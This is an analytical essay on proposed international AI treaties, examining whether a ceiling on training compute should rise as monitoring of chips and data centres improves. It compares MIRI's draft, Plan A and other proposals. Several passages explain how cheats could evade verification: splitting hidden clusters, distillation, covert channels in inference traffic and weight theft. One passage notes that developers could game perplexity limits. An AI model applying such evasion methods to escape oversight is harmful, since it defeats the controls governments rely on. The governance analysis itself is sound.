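# Tying the permitted level of AI training to what monitoring can verify

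## What the rule says and the terms it needs

Companies train large AI models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and models trained with more operations can generally do more. People who think the most capable future models could be catastrophic have proposed that governments agree to limit the number of operations anyone, anywhere, may use in a training run. Such an agreement would achieve little unless each government can check that the others are complying, and the methods for checking are still immature. Some plans would therefore start with a low limit and raise it as those methods improve.

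The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* treats a limit on training operations as second-best to a direct limit on dangerous capabilities. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Operations also need hardware, which is easier to monitor than ideas. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, points out that chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy, and that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

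### The rule and its nearest relatives

A model's *training compute* is the number of operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The *ceiling* is the most training compute an agreement permits for a single run. Under the rule, the ceiling may never exceed the level that existing monitoring can verify, and each certified gain in monitoring raises it. *Certification* is a formal finding, by a named body using a stated test, that monitoring has reached a given level. The usual example of a gain is becoming able to find smaller secret groups of chips. An agreement might start with a low ceiling while inspectors can find only very large secret sites, then multiply it by ten once they have shown that they can also find sites a tenth as big. In this pure form of the rule, neither the passage of time nor progress in making models safe raises the ceiling.

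Read strictly, the first half of the rule also lowers the ceiling when monitoring gets worse, which could happen just because chips have spread to more owners. The second half covers only improvements in monitoring. Treaty drafters would have to decide whether the ceiling can fall as well as rise.

No published treaty draft appears to state the rule in exactly these words, but the closest designs each contain part of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would allow freer use of chips as monitoring improves. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would give inspectors finer control, and owners could then run more safe applications with fewer inspections. The proposal does not tie the ceiling on training to monitoring in the same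 way. The parties may change the ceiling, but the conditions it suggests for lifting restrictions are mostly about safety, such as years of demonstrated success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) builds on that draft. It describes a regime in which inspectors switch off any hardware they cannot verify and keep checking that it stays off, so every improvement in verification lets more permitted work continue. This works like the rule, except that greater assurance unlocks individual chips and sites and does not change the permitted size of the largest run.

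*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers four options for the United States alone. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, intended as a stopgap until the government has measures in place that allow training to resume. The same group's *AI 2040: Plan A* extends pacing to an international effort. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspection similarly comes first, and governments then have a range of limits they can enforce.

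### Checking declared sites, finding hidden ones

"Monitoring" covers two jobs that have little in common in practice, so a claim that monitoring has improved has no clear meaning unless it specifies which one.

One kind of monitoring checks what happens at a *declared data centre*, a site whose owner has reported its chips and opened them to monitoring. In *inference-only verification*, inspectors check only that the chips run approved, existing models and train nothing (inference is the running of a finished model). In *training verification*, training can go ahead, and inspectors check that a declared run keeps to its agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. This is harder because they have to measure an activity instead of confirming its absence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks outsiders can verify some of the relevant facts today or soon, including how much compute a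 site has and how its operator divides it between training and inference. The tools that Koopmanschap and Barten collect for this job include inspectors with continuous physical access, tamper-proof cameras, meters on power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work to see whether the results match. If doubt remains after all of these, the site's power can be cut.

The other job is finding a *hidden cluster*, a group of AI chips that its owner has not declared and nobody monitors. Monitors can't install cameras there because they don't know where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish between new and existing chips. Monitors can follow new chips from the factory to a declared site because so few firms make them, but they have to search for any existing chips that owners don't declare at the start. If that search fails, Koopmanschap and Barten write, "the regime monitors only the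 compute that actors choose to show."

AI Frontiers compares hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. That seems about right for a declared data centre, but it doesn't fit a hidden cluster, because inspectors don't know the cluster exists.

A monitoring system's *detection limit* is the smallest hidden cluster it finds with a stated probability within a stated time. Because clusters mix different kinds of chip, their sizes are given in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Suppose one system finds nine in ten clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents within a year, and another needs three years to do the same. Both can find clusters of that size, but the second gives a cheat three times as long to use one. Koopmanschap and Barten's "enforcement breaking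 point", the compute level at which a given measure stops working, is a similar idea, but it doesn't specify a probability or a time.

Neither job deals with a party that stops hiding and openly leaves the agreement. The danger then depends on *breakout time*, which is how long that party needs to reach the forbidden result with the capacity the agreement allowed it to hold. Scher and colleagues concede that breakout time may be short under their draft, which leaves existing chips in service. If the parties instead scrapped the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

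### From chips to FLOP

FLOP measures a total. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a speed. The two are easy to confuse, and the link between them is one multiplication:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Peak speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers (FP8) about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

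Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their ceiling is 10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI, 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach it. MIRI gives no number format or utilisation with this figure, but it is possible to work backwards. 730 days is about 6.31 × 10^7 seconds, so each of the 16 chips must deliver about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The peak speed of an H100 in FP8 is about 1.98 × 10^15, exactly twice that. The figure therefore assumes 8-bit training at 50% utilisation:

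16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 × (6.31 × 10^7) ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues use the same two assumptions to estimate the cost of training runs, so this reading is fairly safe. In a 16-bit format at the same utilisation, the 16 chips would need four years instead of two. A treaty would have to settle details such as number format and utilisation in advance, because a ceiling in FLOP can't be translated into a number of chips without them.

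Training time falls in proportion to the number of chips. A thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days, and 100,000 of them reach 10^26 in the same time. The two years that protect the low ceiling therefore depend on unmonitored clusters staying as small as 16 chips.

The same formula gives the amount of training that could escape a given detection limit. If monitoring reliably finds clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more within a year, but none smaller, a cluster just under that size could secretly perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the year. That is some thirty times a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so the monitoring could not stop a secret breach of that ceiling. Breaching a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would take the same cluster more than thirty years. The rule nevertheless pairs weak monitoring with a low ceiling, so its defenders need to justify the pairing on other grounds.

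A fixed ceiling also permits more capability over time, because *algorithmic progress*, meaning improvement in methods and data, lowers the compute that a given capability requires. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after a treaty fixes its ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, a training run at the ceiling would produce a capability that required 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. The smallest hidden cluster that monitors need to find shrinks at the same rate. MIRI think the recent trend is even faster. Their draft would restrict research as well as training, largely for this reason.

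### The ceilings on offer

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international control of AI hardware. Four name a ceiling, and the others concentrate on verification and don't set one. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which describes a "Pause Button" system for preventing training runs above agreed levels; *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues; and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table applies the formula above, with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

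| Proposal | Ceiling (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring begins at (FLOP) | H100s that reach the ceiling in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 32 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | about 320 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 32,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 32,000 |

The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. In hardware terms, that is the difference between 32 chips, which fit in a few server cabinets, and 32,000, which need a large building and tens of megawatts of power. Aguirre, like Miotti and colleagues, would start requiring licenses for training at ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would forbid it.

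The lowest ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, is also below the training compute that developers have already used. MIRI estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and that a run at the ceiling costs around a million dollars. MIRI chose such a low figure because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. Models that exist when the agreement begins could stay in use, and developers could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

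Two of the proposals also limit computing speed. Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre sets it at 10^20. Hardware running steadily at 10^20 FLOP/s reaches 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, but at 10^19 it takes more than three years.

### Where politics stands in December 2026

None of these ceilings is close to adoption. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter did not propose a numerical limit. Lifland and colleagues argue that the US government could already require American companies to slow down with almost no preparation, but that preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

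The US government chose a milder approach, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to later laws. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its four points cover internal controls on what models can do, staff with the authority to enforce those controls, outside evaluation, and review by an independent board committee. As press accounts describe them, none of the four limits training compute, and the White House announced no means of enforcement.

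In early December the signatories set dates for their pledges (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, with a board review as an aim for the same day. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work. The pledges also set no compute limit, and no country appears to have a binding ceiling on training compute in force.

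The American and Chinese governments have a dialogue on AI risk, but commentators disagree about whether it should include limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* rejects this approach because it treats the dialogue like an arms-control negotiation. The analyst Paul Triolo does not expect the dialogue to produce arms control, but he thinks the two governments could set up a mechanism for managing crises.

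## The case for raising the ceiling as monitoring improves

Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed to stop training larger models. Inspectors with today's tools would struggle to prove that a large declared data centre was answering customers' questions rather than training. If they can only verify whether a chip is on, they have to assume that every running chip is training. The ceiling they can enforce is then the most training the running chips could do, so a low ceiling forces the governments to switch off nearly all their chips. Once inspectors can recognise a type of permitted work, that work can start again without giving a rival more room to cheat.

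David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty signed now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres turn back on. David is a self-described non-expert, but the point doesn't need much expertise because it follows from not being able to tell two activities apart.

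This is a reason to pair weak monitoring with tight limits, at least at declared data centres. Better detection of hidden clusters doesn't help anyone recognise permitted work, so raising the ceiling on that basis would need a different argument.

### From shutdown to higher ceilings

The full sequence runs from a shutdown to inference-only verification, then to training verification under a ceiling, and finally to higher ceilings.

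In a shutdown, inspectors need to know where the chips are and that they are off. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements also begins with this task. It suggests that inspectors might visit data centres to count the chips and check them for tampering, perhaps under an arrangement like the one in the START nuclear treaty. Both parties need to accept the count before anything restarts, because a chip missing from the inventory could be used for training while the declared ones are idle.

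Companies could serve their existing models again once inspectors can verify that a site is running only inference. This takes two kinds of evidence. The first shows that the site's responses come from the model the company declared. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method that lets a provider commit to a model in advance and then prove that each response came from it. But a chip that is secretly training sends out no responses to check, so the second kind of evidence must account for the rest of the site's computing.

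*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives three thresholds, any one of which would persuade its author that inference checks substantially slow training. Proofs could account for more than 95% of a site's computation. Operators could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would stop a partly trained model from building up there. Or inspectors could recompute outputs strictly enough to keep covert channels (data smuggled out in ordinary traffic) below 0.01% of capacity. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds.

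Slowing training substantially is a much weaker standard than enforcing a ceiling. If proofs account for exactly 95% of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s, the equivalent of 5,000 chips remains unexplained. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, those chips could perform

5,000 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

in a year. Secret training at the site would be twenty times slower than before, but it could still exceed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP by a factor of about 160. Accounting for 99.9% would leave 100 chips' worth, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year, which is still too much for that ceiling.

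Better checks on declared sites also hardly help past a certain point. Suppose hidden clusters hold 0.1% of the world's chips, the optimistic end of AI Futures Project's range. Once inspectors have slowed secret training at declared sites a thousandfold, about as much of it could happen there as in the hidden clusters. Even perfect checks at the declared sites would then only halve the total.

Permitted inference can support forbidden training. A developer can train a small model on a stronger model's outputs to improve it (distillation), or use declared chips to generate practice attempts for a model that a hidden cluster then updates. Because the declared chips really are running inference, a check for training at that site would find nothing wrong. The parties need some limit on this before they can treat inference as harmless. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a set of suggestions for further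 work on AI Futures Project's scenario, lists better ways to bound the gains from distillation among the open problems.

Training verification lets some training resume under a ceiling. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that checking only the total FLOP in each run isn't enough. One reason is that a declared run might start from a model that someone trained in secret, or train on a stronger model's outputs. Its FLOP count would then be accurate but badly understate what went into the finished model. Inspectors would also need to know the starting model, the data and the code. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that existing compute rules depend on self-reporting because no technical method for verifying training exists.

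The last step is to raise the ceiling. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would require evidence that the checks still work on runs ten times larger, spread over more chips and possibly more sites. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests a sensible general standard, that evasion should be "either very likely to be caught, or too small to be consequential". Monitoring also must not weaken the site's own security, because a government might reasonably refuse a higher ceiling if the equipment that verifies its rival's training also gives that rival a way to steal its models.

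### Plan A

Plan A is the most detailed public design with this staged structure. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presented it on 9 July as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo wants it to serve as a minimum standard, meaning that anyone offering a different policy should be able to explain where that policy leads and why the result would be at least as good.

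In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and the parties deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase echoes nuclear deterrence and presumably means that each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapsed. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who wrote an introduction to the plan, development pauses again in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of top human experts.

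Under the plan described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that train frontier models would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while those serving customers would stay private. This fits the two kinds of check fairly well. Inspectors at a private site would only need to confirm that the chips run approved models, and publication by the training sites would give outsiders much of the information needed to verify training.

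In the scenario, training resumes in January 2030, after the consortium behind the deal has become confident in its mitigations. Larsen adds that the date could slip, because the consortium could stay paused for as long as it obviously lacked that confidence. But the plan depends to some extent on the parties eventually agreeing whether they can prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weight theft is a problem for any rule based on finding hidden clusters, because a thief obtains the product of a huge training run without performing it and needs far fewer chips to use the model than to train it.

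The first increase therefore depends on security and agreement between governments as well as monitoring. Evidence of safety matters too, since Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's overall aim as preventing existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Plan A treats good monitoring as necessary but not sufficient for growth, so the ceiling would not rise automatically if inspectors learned to find smaller clusters.

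Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a policy that sounds closer to the rule. Developers would commit to limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until their ability to "understand and monitor AI behavior" reached a concrete milestone. But he means monitoring what models do, which wouldn't catch a government that cheats. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think his limits would be good but less good than other ways of pacing, partly because developers could game them. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly.

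### Growing by chips or by ideas

Plan A restrains capabilities mainly by restricting research into better algorithms while letting the stock of chips grow, even though chips are much easier to monitor than ideas. One reason is the plan's openness. Suppose a covert project has a thousandth of the declared frontier's compute. If declared developers expand tenfold by adding chips, the covert project gains nothing and falls to a ten-thousandth of the frontier. If they instead find and publish methods that are ten times more efficient, the covert project can use them too. It then keeps its relative position and can do ten times as much with the chips it already has.

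The main objection comes from Tom Davidson, whose critique Larsen discusses. It is that the extra chips are "dry tinder". While the deal holds, the rules keep them out of the research that would speed up AI development most, but if it broke down, their owners could quickly redirect them, so breakout time shrinks as the permitted stock grows. Larsen estimates that with a tenth of the research compute, an intelligence explosion (rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) would go about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If the relationship also holds in the other direction, a party that suddenly put ten times as many chips into research would undo most of the delay the agreement had created.

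Larsen accepts that a version of Plan A could answer Davidson by limiting compute instead of algorithms, and that this version would be easier to enforce. Any rising ceiling has a drawback, though, because owners will buy chips to take advantage of each increase and will still have those chips if the monitoring later fails.

A delay until 2040 also needs some assurance that nobody is running a covert project. AI Futures Project models such projects in detail, and one reason for optimism is that a small hidden cluster probably couldn't find a shortcut. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden architectural improvements that need far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. The group also wants to speed up what it calls "silver bullet" technologies, and Larsen names two, lie detectors and privacy-preserving AI auditing. With a reliable lie detector,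 inspectors could question the officials and engineers who would have to know about a secret project, without first locating its chips.

Larsen reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and substantial uncertainty remains. Anyone who expects near-certainty by 2040 is relying on future technology at least as much as on counting chips.

### Reciprocity, investment and the price of a halt

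Neither government is likely to hold back for long if it suspects the other of training in secret. Verification, as Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, put it, can give countries greater confidence that others are keeping shared commitments, which could widen the scope for cooperation between China and the United States. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* makes a similar case for proving claims about AI development instead of trusting assertions and documentation. (Amodo works on verification tools, so it has a stake in the answer.)

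With a rising ceiling, both governments also receive each increase at the same time and under the same test, so neither has to make a concession or ask for one. Either might still want to protect its secrets and refuse checks that expose its best models. Lawfare describes a possible solution called privacy-preserving computation, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to the other that the result is genuine, without showing the data. If that works on AI chips, rivals could verify compliance while revealing very little. However, reciprocity explains only why limits need verification, not why the ceiling should rise, since two governments could verify a permanently fixed ceiling in the same way.

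Several writers want governments to develop verification before they need it, an argument that bears more directly on the link between monitoring and the ceiling. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investments made now can shape which agreements are politically possible later. Panda (2026) draws the same lesson from nuclear weapons in *Trust, but P(verify)* and advises preparing the technical work even while the political opportunity seems unlikely. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue on AI with China to prepare verification measures, so that cooperation remains an option.

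All of these investments would be useful under a fixed ceiling too, but the rule also gives AI companies a motive of their own to make them. The companies want to train larger models, and under a fixed ceiling better monitoring brings them mostly inconvenience. If better monitoring allowed larger runs, the companies with the most money and the best engineers would want to build it. They might also cooperate more willingly with inspectors. Nobody has tested this prediction about incentives on AI, but it seems plausible, and it is probably the strongest argument for an explicit link over a general promise to review the ceiling later.

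The remaining argument is that a halt is easier to accept if it comes with a way to end it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, and he thinks AI has great benefits and can be built safely. Lifland disagrees and wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international deal. Under this plan, if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

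The staged sequence answers part of Amodei's objection. Companies would lose the use of their data centres only until inference checks worked, when the public would regain access to existing models. David (in Somerville) expects a treaty to be less costly and more likely if the tools are closer to ready. That may well be right about cost, but whether a treaty becomes more likely depends on what worries governments. Cheaper inference won't reassure a government that mainly fears falling behind a rival.

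Some supporters of a halt would like it to be less burdensome but don't want it to loosen automatically as monitoring improves. Larsen describes a family of proposals called Plan S, which would stop all frontier progress for at least a few years. The possible conditions for restarting include progress in alignment, lie detectors, uploaded human minds and enhanced human intelligence. Except perhaps for lie detectors, none of these has much to do with monitoring chips.

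### Inference-only verification, or training verification too?

The sequence assumes that training verification will be ready when it is needed. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026), Elizabeth Lui questions whether people who work on verification are giving training verification enough attention. She sees a growing interest in putting inference checks first and warns against placing all or most technical and political bets on them. She isn't claiming that inference-only verification is useless, or that researchers should rush into training verification.

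If only the tools for monitoring inference are developed, companies can serve their old models under inspection while the halt on training holds. But if governments decide some years later that a modest amount of training would be acceptable, they will have no way to tell a modest run from a huge one. They will have to either keep the ceiling at zero or abandon verified limits, and pressure from companies and ministries to restart training will have had years to build.

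Some inference-only measures would widen the gap, because they work by making a data centre bad at training. AI Futures Project, for example, suggests removing the fast network that links racks of chips, which training relies on heavily and inference mostly doesn't. Engineers would have to reinstall the network before training could resume, and inspectors would then lose the protection its removal gave them. Spending on this measure would improve a halt without helping to make verified training possible.

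The argument for the usual order, with inference checks first, is that a halt may be urgent and those checks look achievable sooner. AI Futures Project recommends inference-only verification first and verified training afterwards, so Plan A does include a route back to training. Larsen lists the capacity to retrofit data centres for inference-only use among the work he is most excited about. Until checks on training are ready, inspectors could also audit models after training, though by then a dangerous model would already exist. Both kinds of verification need reliable ways to identify the models, data and code that a site used, so a tool built for inference might also work for training.

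Inference checks are not certain to work either. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage and found that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them. None was adequate against a highly capable state operating the system, which is the kind of opponent that negotiators of a US-China treaty have to plan for. That is a good reason to put more work into inference checks, and someone with a fixed budget might conclude that training verification should wait.

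Lui's warning still seems right for anyone who supports the rule. Inference-only verification is enough for people who want a long halt, so they can treat it as the goal. But raising the ceiling later requires training verification, and because that research takes years, it has to start well before governments want the result.

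## The case for setting the ceiling by danger

With perfect training verification, inspectors would know how many operations a run used and which data and code went into it, but not whether the finished model was safe. Some supporters of limits on training argue that a developer could declare everything accurately and still train a model that causes a catastrophe. They therefore think the ceiling should depend on evidence about how dangerous a run of a given size could be, however good the monitoring is.

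The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, written at MIRI, is the most detailed example of this approach. It starts from the fact that engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and even with a complete record of the run, nobody can say with confidence how the model will act in situations unlike its training. The draft is meant to stop people from building superintelligence by accident as well as on purpose, and an accident can happen to a company that follows every rule. The ceiling is the main protection against such accidents, because monitoring is there to catch cheating.

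Raising the ceiling can also make monitoring harder. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work. Inspectors can mostly ignore the harder job while models are weak. But once a model can automate much of AI research, a data centre that only runs inference could be used to design the model's successor, so inspectors would have to examine what the model was working on. This is a serious problem for a rule that certifies monitoring before allowing larger models, because monitoring good enough to earn an increase might be inadequate for the models that the increase allows.

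### What the draft would limit

The draft sets one ceiling for training a new model and a lower one for further training of an existing model. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to do each amount of training, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
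| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 to 73 days |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Banned | 73 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned | More than 2 years |

Operations on 8-bit numbers count in full, so a developer can't get a larger run past the ceiling by using a less precise number format.

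In the monitored band, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques on an approved list, to keep out newly discovered methods. Inspectors could also ask for copies of the partly trained model, and the treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Tests on these medium-sized models would give the technical body some warning that a given amount of compute was producing more capability than before. The evidence about danger from this kind of monitoring comes from testing models, and finding a smaller hidden cluster would not add to it.

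The separate limit on post-training (further training after a model's initial training) exists because the ceiling came too late for many models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall published weights, so they can only try to prevent anyone from making large changes to those models.

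The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities applies both to chips in one place and to chips in different places that work together or share a fast network, so an owner couldn't avoid it by spreading a cluster across several buildings. A matching limit on the chips' total memory is intended to prevent illicit training across many small sites. Few individuals own this much hardware, and Scher and colleagues consider the training that 16 chips can do in a realistic time to be of minimal risk.

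### Why 10^24

In explaining these numbers, MIRI starts from the aim of letting the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. Setting the ceiling too low wastes a great deal of value and setting it too high could be disastrous, but nobody knows how much training compute is too much.

Developers can use scaling laws to predict from small experiments how well a larger model will predict text. But to judge danger from this score, called loss, they would have to connect it to real-world abilities, which MIRI considers very hard. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, is more favourable to loss. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* replies to Pachocki's proposal for limits based partly on perplexity, which is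 another way of expressing loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. He also points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A developer could presumably make a model much more dangerous at that stage while its loss stayed the same.

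MIRI's third reason is that current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI has said it plans to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI worries about AIs that can do research partly because of verification. If many people had one, governments would find it much harder to enforce limits on research.

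MIRI then argues for caution by comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance and says the right decision is to brake hard. Aaron Scher makes the same argument in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, where he also objects that some plans to race ahead of China leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. This uncertainty is a good reason to stop early, but it doesn't explain why the ceiling should be 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^23 or 10^25. MIRI calls the figures its best guess, says it isn't tied to them, and describes the ceiling as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins.

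MIRI lists algorithmic progress as a secondary consideration. It expects one or two years of such progress before any agreement of this kind takes effect, so the ceiling has to be low enough to allow for it.

The ceiling can also serve different purposes. Someone worried about unemployment might want to prevent any model from surpassing today's best. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, and it hopes that the danger begins well above today's frontier. It still recommends staying below the frontier because it can't tell how far above it the danger begins.

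### Monitoring favours a higher ceiling

MIRI also lists practical monitoring among the secondary considerations, and accepts that this one generally favours higher limits. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. Governments that cared only about enforcement would therefore choose a high ceiling, but MIRI writes that it has "chosen not to prioritize this consideration very much."

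It also admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. That matters because secret training on 16 chips is supposed to be impractical, since they would need two years to reach the ceiling. MIRI adds that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and might be detected. But a cheat who can hide 16 chips can probably hide ten such groups, and if the training can be spread across them, the 160 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days. Each group would be well below 100 chips, the size under which Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult.

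A ceiling that inspectors can't fully enforce may still be worth having. Suppose a cheat has a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, which can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year whatever the treaty permits. Lowering the ceiling from that level to 10^24 wouldn't stop the cheat, but it would keep every law-abiding company below 10^24. If the danger begins somewhere between those two figures, the lower ceiling prevents an accident at any of those companies. Someone who mainly fears accidents at the leading companies should find this persuasive. A government that mainly fears a rival's secret project gains much less from the lower ceiling and still loses the applications that larger training runs would have made possible.

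The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from the University of Oxford, is a useful counterweight to MIRI's ranking. It recommends that thresholds be justified and account for uncertainty, but also that outsiders be able to verify them and governments be able to enforce them. MIRI's ceiling does well on justification and uncertainty but much less well on verification and enforcement. The survey also favours using several types of threshold for different purposes, such as triggering closer scrutiny or pausing development. The draft's monitored band is similar, since it lets inspectors act before a run reaches the ceiling.

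Better monitoring would still bring large benefits under the draft, mostly by letting people use their chips more freely. If the technical body can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off. Similarly, a factory that inspectors can't track must stop making AI chips until they can track it. Scher and colleagues hope that secure mechanisms on the chips will eventually allow remote monitoring, as well as finer control that would permit more safe applications. They use an estimate of two to five years for developing these mechanisms, with weaker versions available sooner. Until then, they want chips gathered where inspectors can visit.

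So under the draft, better monitoring could allow a factory or a data centre to restart, but it would not raise the limit on the size of training runs. Raising that limit would take evidence about safety. Besides the record of success in alignment research that Scher and colleagues suggest, the conditions might include agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious development project under global monitoring. The last condition involves monitoring, but it would not be enough without the others.

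### Larger runs have caused no catastrophe

Many people will find a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP absurdly low. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five hundred times as much, and the resulting models caused no catastrophe. Sixteen H100s would need about a thousand years to complete one of those runs. One critic of the draft suggested raising the limit on unmonitored clusters to 64 H100s, calculating that such a cluster would still need about 50 years to match the frontier, even if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

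Existing laws also set higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. These laws impose duties on developers above the threshold but don't forbid the training, so in practice MIRI's proposal is stricter than it looks from the numbers alone.

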